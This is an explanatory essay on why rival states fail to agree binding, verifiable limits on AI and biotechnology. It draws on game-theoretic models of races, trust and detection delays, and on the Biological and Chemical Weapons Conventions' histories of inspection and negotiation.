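# Why major powers struggle to agree binding rules on AI and biotechnology, and why the rules arrive years after the capability

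## The coordination problem between rival states

Artificial intelligence and biotechnology are dual-use technologies, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment and software can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine has much of what it would need to make the virus more dangerous. An AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. Because the harm can cross borders, states have reason to want limits on one another's programmes, and the usual way to set such limits is a treaty. But the states with the largest programmes have mostly issued declarations and pledges, and passed separate laws at home.

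Scholars of international relations often explain this kind of failure with two-player games in which both players would gain from restraint but neither can count on the other to show it. The games are crude, but they let scholars work out how quickly a state must catch a cheating rival for a promise of restraint to be worth anything.

### Who would have to agree, and on what

A rule on AI or biotechnology has little effect unless the major powers accept it. In AI, those are mainly the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, puts China's expected AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion, against $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. Together they outspend the rest of the world. The EU matters mostly as a regulator and a market, the UK as a smaller centre of research, and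 Russia where the subject is weapons. Biotechnology is more spread out. The same powers have large programmes, but so do many smaller states, and a competent university laboratory can do work that any serious limit would have to cover.

An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would have to specify which models or how much computing power to limit, and which military uses to forbid. An agreement on biotechnology would have to distinguish forbidden work on dangerous organisms from medical research that looks much the same, and specify who may buy synthetic DNA. Either agreement would also need verification, which means checking through inspections, monitoring or data whether each party complies.

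### From declaration to duty

News reports often use "agreement" for texts with different legal force. A treaty is a binding rule that creates a legal obligation even if no one can enforce it, while a declaration, pledge or guideline is a voluntary framework that a government can drop without breaking the law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that governs treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

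Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to it. Where a treaty requires ratification, the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains that signature only shows willingness to continue the process. The state must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries first requires a vote in the legislature. Even then, the treaty does not bind the state until it enters into force, typically after a set number of ratifications. A treaty or law already in force can also postpone particular duties to a later date.

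Years can pass between these steps. Negotiators finished the Vienna Convention in 1969. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's printed edition (1980) records that Britain ratified it on 25 June 1971 and that it entered into force more than eight years later, on 27 January 1980. Any measure of how late rules arrive therefore depends on which of these dates it uses.

### Two games

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their own programme or to race, without knowing the other's choice. Each outcome has a score for each state, with the row state's score listed first. Higher scores are better.

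| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two rival states each choose whether to race or hold back. If its rival holds back, a state scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is a point better either way, so both states race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3. A state races out of ambition, to get ahead of a rival that holds back, and out of fear of falling behind one that races. A treaty that only records a promise doesn't change any of these scores.

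The payoff of racing alone may be lower, say 2.5 instead of 4, for example because the racer could be hurt by its own work, through a pathogen that escapes or an AI system that its developers cannot control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium around that perceived danger. The best reply to restraint is then restraint, at 3 against 2.5, while the best reply to racing is still racing, at 2 against 1. Two outcomes are stable: both states restrain, or both race. In either case, neither state gains by changing course alone. Neither is now tempted to exploit the other's restraint, so the problem is whether each trusts the other to restrain.

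In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described this second game using Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but each may still chase the rabbit because he doubts that the others will stay.

A state should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will do the same is above 2/3. Its expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, and the first is larger only above that threshold. A state that puts the probability at 60 per cent should therefore still race, even if both states would prefer mutual restraint.

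Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, the outcome worth 1 in the table, drives the problem more than anything else. The arithmetic supports this view. Raising that payoff from 1 to 1.8, with the rest of the trust game unchanged, lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how badly being cheated would hurt a state. Someone who expects a lead of a few months to be decisive will put the payoff of restraining alone far below 1 and find almost no level of trust sufficient, unlike someone who expects the laggard to catch up.

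### Repetition and the speed of detection

States deal with each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to race later if the other cheats now. Suppose the harsher game, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, repeats forever. Each state restrains itself until it finds out that the other has cheated, which takes k periods, and then races forever.

Let d be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. Permanent restraint is worth 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 4 for k periods and 2 in every period after that, which adds up to [4(1 − d^k) + 2d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 2d^k, or

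d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

Slow detection can undo an agreement between states that both want it and care about the future. If cheating is detected after one period, d has to be at least 0.50, so even a rather impatient government would comply. The minimum rises to about 0.84 if detection takes four periods and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. A government that weights each coming year at 0.9 will keep to an agreement if the rival catches cheating within six years, and will break it if the rival needs seven.

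The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone yields 10, the right-hand side rises from 1/2 to 7/8, and detection after four periods then requires a d of about 0.97. Many people in governments and companies describe advanced AI as a prize of this kind.

The formula makes two assumptions that favour agreement. The first is that detection leads to punishment. On the table's numbers it should, since a state that has been cheated goes from 1 to 2 when it starts racing again. But a government may also value the agreement for its own sake and ignore the cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. Whatever the institute's leanings, k has to cover the time needed to respond to cheating as well as the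 time needed to detect it.

The other generous assumption is that states will always have a later chance to retaliate. A state that gains a permanent advantage by cheating during the k periods has no reason to fear retaliation. This is unlikely with tariffs but a real possibility with some weapons. For AI, it depends on how fast capability grows, which is why Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, centres a model of an AI pause on the shrinking time to respond. Even where the condition holds, permanent racing is also a stable outcome, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

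### What inspectors see

Inspections seem to address the problem of slow detection, since a state that means to comply can open its sites and prove it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating therefore cannot by itself explain the lack of arms control, because states could dispel that fear by granting access but mostly refuse.

Their explanation is that access shows an inspector more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns the layout of the base. In their formal model one state may arm and the other monitors it, and a deal has to pass two tests at the same level of openness. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a floor. It must also reveal so little of military use that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets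 a ceiling. When the floor lies above the ceiling, no deal exists that both sides would keep. Without the second test there would always be a deal, however tempting the prize, because openness could be increased until cheating came to light at once. (In the formula above, k = 0 makes the left side equal to 1.)

Coe and Vaynman test this argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed inspectors until the invasion of 2003. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, where he lived and which were large enough to hide weapons work. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him and the CIA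 had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime, which attributes a great deal to one cause. There is much firmer evidence, from recordings of Iraqi officials' own meetings, that they worried inspections would compromise the regime's security.

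Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on large warships but not on aircraft or land forces. Large warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused inspection partly because it did not want France to see how low its stocks of war material were.

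The trade-off can be eased, though. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round, negotiators reached a treaty after settling on narrower access, with a sensor at one production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also name trusted third-party inspectors and better remote sensing as ways to ease the trade-off.

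AI and biotechnology look more like the aircraft than the battleships. According to Coe and Vaynman, a capability needs closer inspection when it is small, when a state can produce it quickly at many sites, and when it resembles something civilian. Data centres are large and hard to hide, which helps inspectors, but the software running inside them is easy to hide and is also the commercial and military secret. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI also poses a problem that the missile case did not, because an inspector with full access to a training run may still be unable to tell what the finished model will be able to do.

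States could avoid some of this by limiting civilian technology as well as military technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on all motor vehicles would have made interwar limits on mechanised forces easy to check, but the economic damage would have been unacceptable. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, treat this as the general dilemma of dual-use technology, since states want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Most of the value of AI and biotechnology comes from their civilian uses.

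### Bargaining over the terms

The example so far has allowed only one agreement, worth 3 to each side. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a real treaty can take many forms and that rivals rank them differently, so they have to settle on one before there is anything to enforce. The terms also affect enforcement. If the deal gives one state 3.4 and the other 2.6, the right-hand side of the detection formula becomes (4 − 2.6)/(4 − 2) = 0.7 for the second state. With detection after four periods, that state needs a d of about 0.91, compared with 0.84 under an equal deal.

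Fearon's main result is that patient states hold out longer for better terms, which delays agreement. Most earlier writers held that states which care about the future cooperate more easily, and the detection formula supports them. Fearon adds a bargaining phase before enforcement. Two deals are possible, each state prefers a different one, and each holds out, though the delay harms it, until one gives way. Once they agree, they enforce the deal much as described above. A patient state expects to live with the terms for a long time, so better terms are worth more to it, and it also minds the waiting less.

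In the equilibria of the model that involve delay, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the values that one of the states puts on the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the yearly discount rate, which is low when patience is high. Fearon's own example sets x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and r at 10 per cent. The expected wait is then one year. At 5 per cent it is two years, and at 2 per cent it is five.

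He finds the pattern in the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to face each other for decades, which should have favoured a bargain, but they pursued an arms race instead. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was waiting for better terms. In a memo of June 1955 he argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output for ever, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". Satellites later made it possible to count missiles from above, and the talks that produced the arms limits of 1972 then stalled mostly over which missiles to count and how many to allow, and much less over cheating.

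Fearon acknowledges that his result depends on there being only two possible deals. If negotiators can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction about delay. He also presents the Cold War material as a preliminary check, not a full test. In later work, the political scientist Tingley reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. When a state expects its bargaining position to weaken, valuing the future more gives it more reason to choose conflict now. This mechanism may be the more worrying one for two states whose AI programmes are growing at different speeds.

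Another of Fearon's predictions fits the record on AI well. He writes that when governments expect that no deal could be enforced, they will discuss how to make monitoring feasible, commit to vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The quarrels over wording that observers see in negotiations are therefore poor evidence that verification does not matter, because the talks in which it matters most may never begin.

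### Where the games mislead

This analysis takes the payoffs as given, but governments have to estimate them. Jervis stressed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel. He cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides faced the same options but judged the payoffs differently. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

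Some governments may be in neither of the two games above. If a state prefers an open race to any agreement it could get, there is no shared gain to protect, and neither inspection nor trust will help. Political scientists call this deadlock. Wilkinson and colleagues describe something close to it when they write that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it chooses. Fearon warns against diagnosing deadlock too quickly, because a state holding out for better terms looks the same from outside. He also thinks that choosing the right two-by-two game is so hard because such games are bad models of what leaders face. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, had already called the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt usually inadequate for this purpose.

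States also contain groups with different interests. In the 1980s the Soviet political leadership concluded that its military opposed missile inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and it could then accept them. The people weighing the payoffs to the Soviet Union had changed, though the payoffs themselves had not changed much. According to a summary by New Books Network (2026), Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

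Divisions within each state are an even bigger complication in AI, because private companies increasingly control the computing power, the leading models and the direction of research. A government that agreed to restrain frontier AI would be promising that companies with their own rivals and investors would comply, and it would depend on those companies for much of its information about whether it was keeping that promise.

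## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing inspections

Every major power has accepted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a binding treaty that gives them no way to check on one another. It has 189 member states, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). It is the only core treaty on weapons of mass destruction without a verification system. Governments have tried twice to add one. The first attempt collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the second reached its last scheduled week of talks in December 2026.

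### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. Members had nine months from the treaty's entry into force in 1975 to destroy what they held or turn it to peaceful use. They also promised not to help anyone else acquire such weapons and to enforce the ban on everyone in their territory, including companies and universities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

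The convention's ban rests on what analysts call the general purpose criterion rather than on a list of forbidden organisms. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this criterion prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore already covers pathogens that nobody has discovered or built, and fifty years of new biology have not made it obsolete. But the criterion also makes compliance partly a matter of intention. A culture of anthrax bacteria that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons laboratory, even though it looks the same.

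In return for giving up biological weapons, members gained a right under Article X to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries care more about this promise than about any other part of the treaty, and it has complicated every attempt to add inspections.

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto any Council investigation.

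### Why there were no inspections in 1972

The United States could accept a ban without inspections because it had decided that a rival's cheating would do it little harm. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers regarded germ weapons as slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. They also saw that germ weapons offered poorer states a cheap means of mass killing, so a general ban served American interests even if nobody could enforce it. In the trust game described earlier, the American payoff for restraining alone was almost as high as the payoff for racing, so the United States needed very little trust in its rival.

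The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. Britain, whose 1968 proposal started the talks, wanted the UN Secretary-General to be able to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union put forward in 1971 left this out. Armed forces valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, so governments were less willing to ban chemical weapons without inspections. The negotiators therefore dealt with biological weapons first and postponed chemical weapons, along with the harder argument over inspection.

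### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union did not share the American view of how useful germ weapons were. Soon after signing the treaty, its leaders greatly expanded their programme. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company while doing weapons research alongside the military's laboratories. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

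In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the site. The official explanation did not change until 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

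Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. By then Biopreparat had been running for about fifteen years. Under the detection formula from the earlier example, with fifteen one-year periods, a government would gain more from keeping its promise than from breaking it only if it valued each coming year at more than 95 per cent of the current one. The treaty was an even weaker deterrent than this suggests, because the formula is based on the cheated state retaliating in kind. The United States had given up germ weapons for its own reasons and did not resume them when it found out.

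Without inspections, a state that complied with the convention also could not prove it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

That tour was part of a short experiment in mutual visits. American and British experts who went to Biopreparat sites in 1991 saw things that were hard to reconcile with civilian research, though their hosts denied everything. The three governments agreed on wider visits in 1992, but the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s amid disputes over access to Western companies and to Russia's military laboratories, which Russia never opened. Still, the visits had given the experts grounds for suspicion within days. Regular inspections would probably have made a programme as large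 as the Soviet one hard to hide, though a much smaller one might escape detection.

### What an inspector would look for

Nuclear and chemical inspectors rely heavily on material balances. They compare how much of a controlled substance enters a plant with how much leaves or remains, and ask about any difference. As CBW Events points out, this works badly for living organisms because they reproduce and die. A bacterium that divides every half hour in good conditions has about a million descendants after ten hours. A state can therefore destroy its stock in front of witnesses, keep one vial in a freezer and regrow the stock later. Unlike a missing gram of plutonium, a missing gram of bacteria gives inspectors almost no indication of how much a state could have a month later.

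Inspectors would also learn little from the equipment. The steel tanks in which companies grow bacteria for vaccines, enzymes or pesticides could also grow bacteria for weapons, and a crew can sterilise them between uses. CBW Events observes that so many industries now use biological methods that the term "biotechnology industry" has become misleading. The spread of these methods has also increased the number of places an inspector might want to see.

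The small size of a germ factory is perhaps the worst of these problems. Around 1999 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran an exercise called Project Bacchus to find out whether a small plant built from equipment that anyone could buy would be detected. A team built one in the Nevada desert and made harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium, and by published accounts its purchases raised no alarm. A plant of that size would fit inside an ordinary commercial building, and no inspectorate could visit every building that might hold one.

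Inspectors have nonetheless uncovered a biological programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq found that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria feed, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted to having produced biological agents. So a material balance can work in biology if it tracks nutrients. But Iraq had granted those inspectors access after losing a war, and it took them four years to get the admission.

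Delegates at the August 2025 talks agreed that no verification system is perfect but did not decide how close to perfect one would have to be. More money does not settle the question, because, as CBW Events notes, doubling the verification budget does not double confidence in the way that doubling the budget for aid projects might double the aid.

### From an expert study to a draft protocol

In 1991, as the Cold War was ending and after Western governments had heard Pasechnik's account, the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. In its September 1993 report, the group identified 21 possible measures, some on-site and some off-site, and cautiously concluded that some of them would strengthen the treaty. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft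 a legally binding protocol. It started work in 1995.

Progress was slow. A negotiating paper from March 1997, in a report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), proposed that each state submit an initial declaration within a fixed time after the protocol entered into force. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on, which in that sentence included the number of days, the organisation that would receive the declaration and the word "verification".

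By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text to replace the brackets. States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international organisation would send small teams to some of the declared sites, chosen at random and with advance notice, to check whether the declarations were plausible. It could also arrange visits to clear up a doubtful declaration. A member state with serious suspicions could request a full investigation, including of undeclared sites, subject to a vote in the organisation's executive council. During any visit the host could cover equipment or close off rooms to protect secrets, a practice known as managed access.

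### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft inspection protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating noticeably easier to detect and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. Such a state could leave its weapons site off the declaration or clean it up before visitors arrived, and a visit that found nothing might make the state wrongly appear innocent.

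Mahley also said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States had the largest biodefence programme and the largest biotechnology industry, so it would have had to declare a great deal and open many sites to visitors. A visitor to a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases American soldiers had no protection against. In a drug factory, a strain of bacteria or the settings on a production line could be very valuable to a competitor. The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against random visits for years. The US government also worried that the protocol would weaken its freedom to refuse exports.

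European governments and many arms control specialists replied that the protocol needed only to be better than nothing, not to detect violations reliably. A state with an illegal programme would have had to either declare a site and risk a visit, or conceal it and risk an investigation if anyone's intelligence service found out. At the time, it faced neither risk. To answer concerns about secrecy, they pointed to managed access, which governments had tested in practice visits, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors already visited American chemical companies. Some added that American negotiators had spent years narrowing the declarations and visits and were now complaining that the result was weak.

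Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that inspections will seem both too weak to catch anyone and too intrusive to accept when deterring cheating requires more openness than a state can tolerate. Both complaints can then be sincere, even if making them together looks like bad faith, and making the inspections less intrusive also makes them less able to catch cheats. It is harder to say whether biology is such a case. The American government clearly had things it did not want others to see. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the government had been running secret biodefence projects, including Project Bacchus and the construction of a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics thought other countries ought to know about projects like these, because an outsider could not easily tell them from weapons work.

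The United States was the most visible obstacle to the protocol, but other states had objections too. Iran, China, Pakistan and others wanted the protocol to restrain exporters who refused to sell them equipment and materials. Russia wanted agreed definitions and threshold quantities of agents, which many Western states feared would narrow the general purpose criterion. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva during the last stages of the talks and later chaired the 2022 working group, has recalled that delegations were still far apart on many fundamental issues. Dozens of states had said they were ready to finish on the basis of Tóth's text, but it is unknown how many of the other objections would have remained if the United States had accepted it.

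At the next review conference, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. The group has not met since, although its mandate still formally exists. The members relied instead on confidence-building measures, annual returns in which states describe their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. These are the treaty's only formal transparency tool, and they were not designed to judge compliance. By early December 2025, a record 117 states had submitted that year's return, but more than a third of the members had not.

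One neglected consequence of the collapse is that governments have not, according to CBW Events, thoroughly examined the science of verification together since VEREX reported in 1993. That was long before cheap DNA synthesis or the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

### The working group of 2022

The members returned to the subject in December 2022, when a review conference under the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate appears in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It gave the group fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, required it to work by consensus, so that one objecting state can stop a decision, and allowed it to consider "possible legally-binding measures". Its seven topics were:

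- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states under biological attack, and preparation for it
- organisation and finance

The review conference also asked for recommendations on two permanent mechanisms. One would review new science and advise the members on it. As of February 2026, the plan was for a large review group open to all members, a committee of up to 25 independent experts to write the reports, and temporary groups to work on particular topics. The other mechanism would match countries that need help, for instance with disease surveillance or laboratory safety, with countries that can provide it, and would run a fund for this purpose. Western states are generally more interested in the scientific mechanism, and developing countries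 in the cooperation one. The two are now so closely linked that, according to CBW Events, neither is likely to pass without the other. Delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

The group has aimed much lower on verification than the negotiators of the 1990s did. Delegates broadly agree that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up a further working group to discuss verification for about twenty days a year. The treaty's small secretariat estimated that this would cost around $600,000 a year, or roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's current budget. CBW Events outlines a hopeful sequence in which that group reports to the following review conference, around 2032, and substantive negotiations come after. It adds that a new institution would be a decade or more away even if talks on a legal instrument began at once.

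Success would therefore mean an agreement to keep talking about verification. Fearon predicted this kind of talk when governments expect no enforceable deal. A kinder explanation is that nobody could sensibly negotiate inspections based on a study from 1993, and both explanations are probably true.

Even the less ambitious parts have been hard to settle. In December 2024, support was growing for a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two mechanisms early. On the second-to-last evening of that month's session, Russia announced an interpretation of the group's mandate that ruled this out, which ended the plan. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, signed a paper setting out the opposite interpretation, but the group decides by consensus, so they could not override Russia.

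### Transfers, sanctions and the scope of verification

The oldest dispute is over who may refuse to sell biological equipment and materials to whom. Exporting countries, most of them Western, insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone build a weapon, and they can cite their treaty duty not to assist such programmes. Importing countries cite Article X and want to be able to challenge refusals. Some also argue that economic sanctions in general ("unilateral coercive measures" in UN documents) are incompatible with the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session.

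At that session India and Norway brought the two camps together in a small room, with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. India and Norway got agreement on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had accepted. Disagreements over single words held up other passages. In one exchange, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript, the United States wanted to say that the new advisory group "may" provide a factual report on strengthening cooperation under Article X, because it disliked the implications of "should". Iran rejected "may" and asked for something stronger. France proposed leaving all the options open.

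States have disagreed about what verification should cover. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require the destruction of stocks. Some states objected that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the one on helping others to acquire weapons. Others wanted verification to cover "all provisions", including Article X, so that an inspectorate would also check whether rich countries were sharing their technology. Members also disagree on whether every verification measure must be legally binding or whether voluntary ones could supplement a binding core. In August a Dutch facilitator used the language of Article I to draft a compromise on what the future group would discuss, and by the end of the week delegates had agreed to almost all of that part.

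The United States and China both say they want verification, but they may agree on little beyond that. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration was "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In November 2025 a Chinese policy paper called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. CBW Events doubted the American idea, questioning whether a shared system could safely learn from classified data and whether states would trust an AI whose workings nobody could see. At the August 2026 session, American diplomats were still raising questions about the words "legally-binding".

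According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a large majority of delegations support the general direction of the draft, but two, Iran and Russia, have raised objections in recent sessions. Iran has long objected to the substance, while Russia's objections have seemed procedural. In December 2025 Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. CBW Events could not tell whether it was trying to improve the text or use up the time, and found no clear sign of what either government wants from the treaty. Some of the states that used to block modest proposals because verification was not on the agenda are now delaying a process that would return verification to the agenda.

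The United States has also become harder to predict. In 2022 it argued for endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, named after a Chinese city. By August 2026 it wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them. It has resisted letting bodies that are not member states, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund, although the Netherlands has hinted that it will not contribute if the EU cannot.

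### The last sessions

The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the treaty entered into force. In its December session that year, it took five days to get through twenty pages of a 29-page draft. It then began marking text green if agreed in formal meetings and yellow if agreed informally. The share of the draft marked green or yellow rose from about 60 per cent to about 75 per cent during the February 2026 session, and was 93.5 per cent when the ninth session closed on 21 August 2026.

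That figure overstates how close the members are. Much of the draft requires little of states. The October 2025 version, for example, "encouraged" them to develop voluntary codes of conduct and to watch for worrying technologies. The uncoloured remainder includes the issues that Meyer, as chairman, had set aside because they were blocking everything else, such as whether the new bodies must themselves work by consensus. Meyer compared the last few per cent to the final steps of a climb in the Himalayas. The agreement is also provisional, because no state has to stand by any paragraph it accepted unless the members adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, some delegations reopened passages that they had approved in informal talks.

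Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, told the other delegates in his farewell speech on the session's last day that he remained optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). He said the members would then be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the group, because they were not going to repeat the work.

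UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the tenth and last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. On the opening day, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He said the treaty still lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The result of the session is pending.

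If the group adopts its report, the 2027 review conference must still approve it and may reopen the text. If the group does not adopt it, CBW Events expects many states to refuse to fund another four years of talks. A few delegates have begun to ask whether states could work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of an attack but not inspections to prevent one. It also has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would avoid the argument over transfers.

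## Binding limits that rival powers accepted: chemical weapons and ozone

Governments left chemical weapons out of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and needed another twenty years to agree on a treaty for them. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. The United States, Russia and China all joined. They had already accepted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), under which the world has stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer. Rivals can therefore agree on binding limits, even for dual-use industries, but both treaties had advantages that AI and biotechnology may not share.

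### Lists, declarations and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding or using chemical weapons, and members that had any must declare and destroy them. Like the biological treaty, it defines what is banned by purpose, so it covers any toxic chemical held without a permitted one. It also lists specific chemicals in three schedules, which give inspectors a starting point. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin, and a few chemicals with almost no other use. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients that have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

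Each year members declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit plants that exceed 200 tonnes. Members also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check the declarations on site. They normally visit 241 industrial sites a year, although the OPCW planned only 200 visits a year for 2024 and 2025. In its guidance, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells officials who escort inspectors to protect the plant's confidential information.

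A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, explains that inspectors can then visit any facility on the suspect's territory, declared or undeclared. The suspect has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The suspect may shield secrets through managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them into the site. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

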